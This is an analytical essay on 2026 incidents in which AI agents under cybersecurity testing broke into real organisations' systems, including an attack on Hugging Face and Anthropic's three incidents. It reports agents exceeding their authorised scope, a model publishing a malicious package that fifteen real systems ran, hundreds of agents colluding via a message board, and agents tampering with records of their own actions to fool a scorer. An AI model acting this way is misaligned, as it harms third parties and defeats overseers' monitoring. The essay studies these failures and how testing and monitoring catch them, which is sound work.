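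Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a new alert about OpenAI's systems led its staff back to ExploitGym, and this time they began stopping the runs within six hours. They connected the two events on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

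OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident is a poor test of it. The June alert also reached staff but didn't stop anything. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this rule may therefore matter more than the new monitoring.

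### How often it happened

OpenAI had no estimate beforehand of how often its agents would attack systems outside a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a related behaviour, cheating in cybersecurity tests, but announced its results on 21 July, after the attack was over. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of the tests.

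A rate measured on single agents would probably have been misleading anyway, because the rule of three and similar formulas assume that each run is independent. Whether an agent attacked Hugging Face depended heavily on what other agents were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board.

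The rate also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's public products. The company doesn't give the rates themselves.

Anthropic did publish a count, after OpenAI's disclosure led it to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 runs, a model got into the systems of a real organisation. The six runs involved three organisations. The tests required models to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of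 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

The six runs amount to about one in 23,500. Someone who read 10,000 of the transcripts at random would have had a little over a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. But this rate can't be used to predict the results of other tests. Four of the six runs came from a single scenario, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, so a different name might have reduced the count to two.

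The earliest incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed them until July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. By the time it published, it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the break-ins on its own.

The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it before the hosting site automatically removed it about an hour later. The newest model, an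 internal one, broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in the three incidents but cautions that they are not a controlled comparison. Mythos 5 treated real systems as fair targets because it mistook them for part of a test. This is the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave unusually well.

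### Tests that gave warning

Other tests have caught dangerous behaviour before it harmed anyone outside. AISI tested in simulations whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks*, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI's own safety overview reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, which seems to contradict AISI's result. The company's tests included a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Both results could be correct, because a model can improve on average and still be worse in a rare situation. Ordinary coding work seldom gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI was looking for attacks in a setting where they were possible.

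According to the AI news publication Transformer, AISI noted that Astra might behave better in the real world than in the test, because it often considered the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. But AISI also pointed out that models from other companies had attacked real systems after wrongly calling parts of their surroundings simulated. Given what happened with Mythos 5, a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated offers little reassurance.

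OpenAI released Astra with a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

When a developer acts on a warning like this, nobody finds out how accurate it was. If GPT-6.1 Astra is never released, there will be no rate from public use to compare with the test results. Similarly, an inspector who closes a bridge may well be right to do so, but nobody learns whether it would have stood for another twenty years.

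### The cases compared

| Case | Did anyone test for it? | Did it show up in tests? | Did anyone estimate its frequency beforehand? | Who noticed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No | Not in the scores, but some expert testers felt uneasy | No | Those testers, then users after release |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Not adequately | No | No published estimate | OpenAI staff, during limited internal use |
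| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | No, the test measured ability | Yes, it began in training and happened during a test | No | Hugging Face noticed the attack, but OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs |
| Anthropic's three incidents, 2026 | No, the tests measured ability | Yes, but nobody noticed for up to three months | No, only a count afterwards | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Yes, for the simulated setting | AISI |
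| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No published estimate | OpenAI |

The first two cases call for new tests. In the next two, records of existing tests already showed the behaviour, and OpenAI and Anthropic needed to read those records sooner and act on what they found. More ability tests would not have helped, and might have created more chances for something to go wrong.

Nobody can tell from such a list how often testing fails. Developers have little reason to announce faults that they find and fix during testing, and nobody reports the conversations in which nothing goes wrong. Leaving these out makes testing seem to fail more often than it does. The list also leaves out incidents that nobody has detected, which makes testing seem to fail less often. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

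The number of known incidents also depends on who is looking for them. Anthropic's came to light because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testing organisations described further cases on 4 August. One of them, AISI, had documented 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the others involved another company's models. People had started checking, so the number of reports in two weeks doesn't show that models had suddenly become worse.

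Of the four cases that caused trouble outside a simulation, only the GPT-4o update was a public release. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's incidents happened in tests where models were told to break into computers and the usual safeguards were left out. They are therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's agent will do something similar. But the agents entered the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part. Because tests can do harm, waiting until the release decision to ask what a model might do is too late.

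### How people stopped them

People withdrew the GPT-4o update, paused the long-running model and ended the attack on Hugging Face, although Anthropic's newest model stopped its own attack without being told to. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI later shut down the model mainly responsible. Hugging Face also had help from AI, as Timothy B. Lee would expect. It analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, after safeguards on leading American models had blocked requests to examine the evidence.

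This counts against the idea that people are already helpless, but it was partly luck, because the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off access. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators, had ended around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

The incident also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that many copies of an AI would cooperate against people. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They did this even though their reasoning described the attack as unethical and outside their task. However, they faced the same scorer, so they had an obvious shared aim, and their cooperation sometimes turned into conflict. It is much less clear that copies doing unrelated jobs for different owners would find a shared aim.

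None of this shows how people would fare against a system trying to defeat them. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. But in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents tampered with the records of their own actions to try to fool the automated scorer. The behavior the investigators found was small-scale, but they couldn't rule out having missed more. Agents trying to hide their actions from people could use the same skill against the monitors that developers now depend on.
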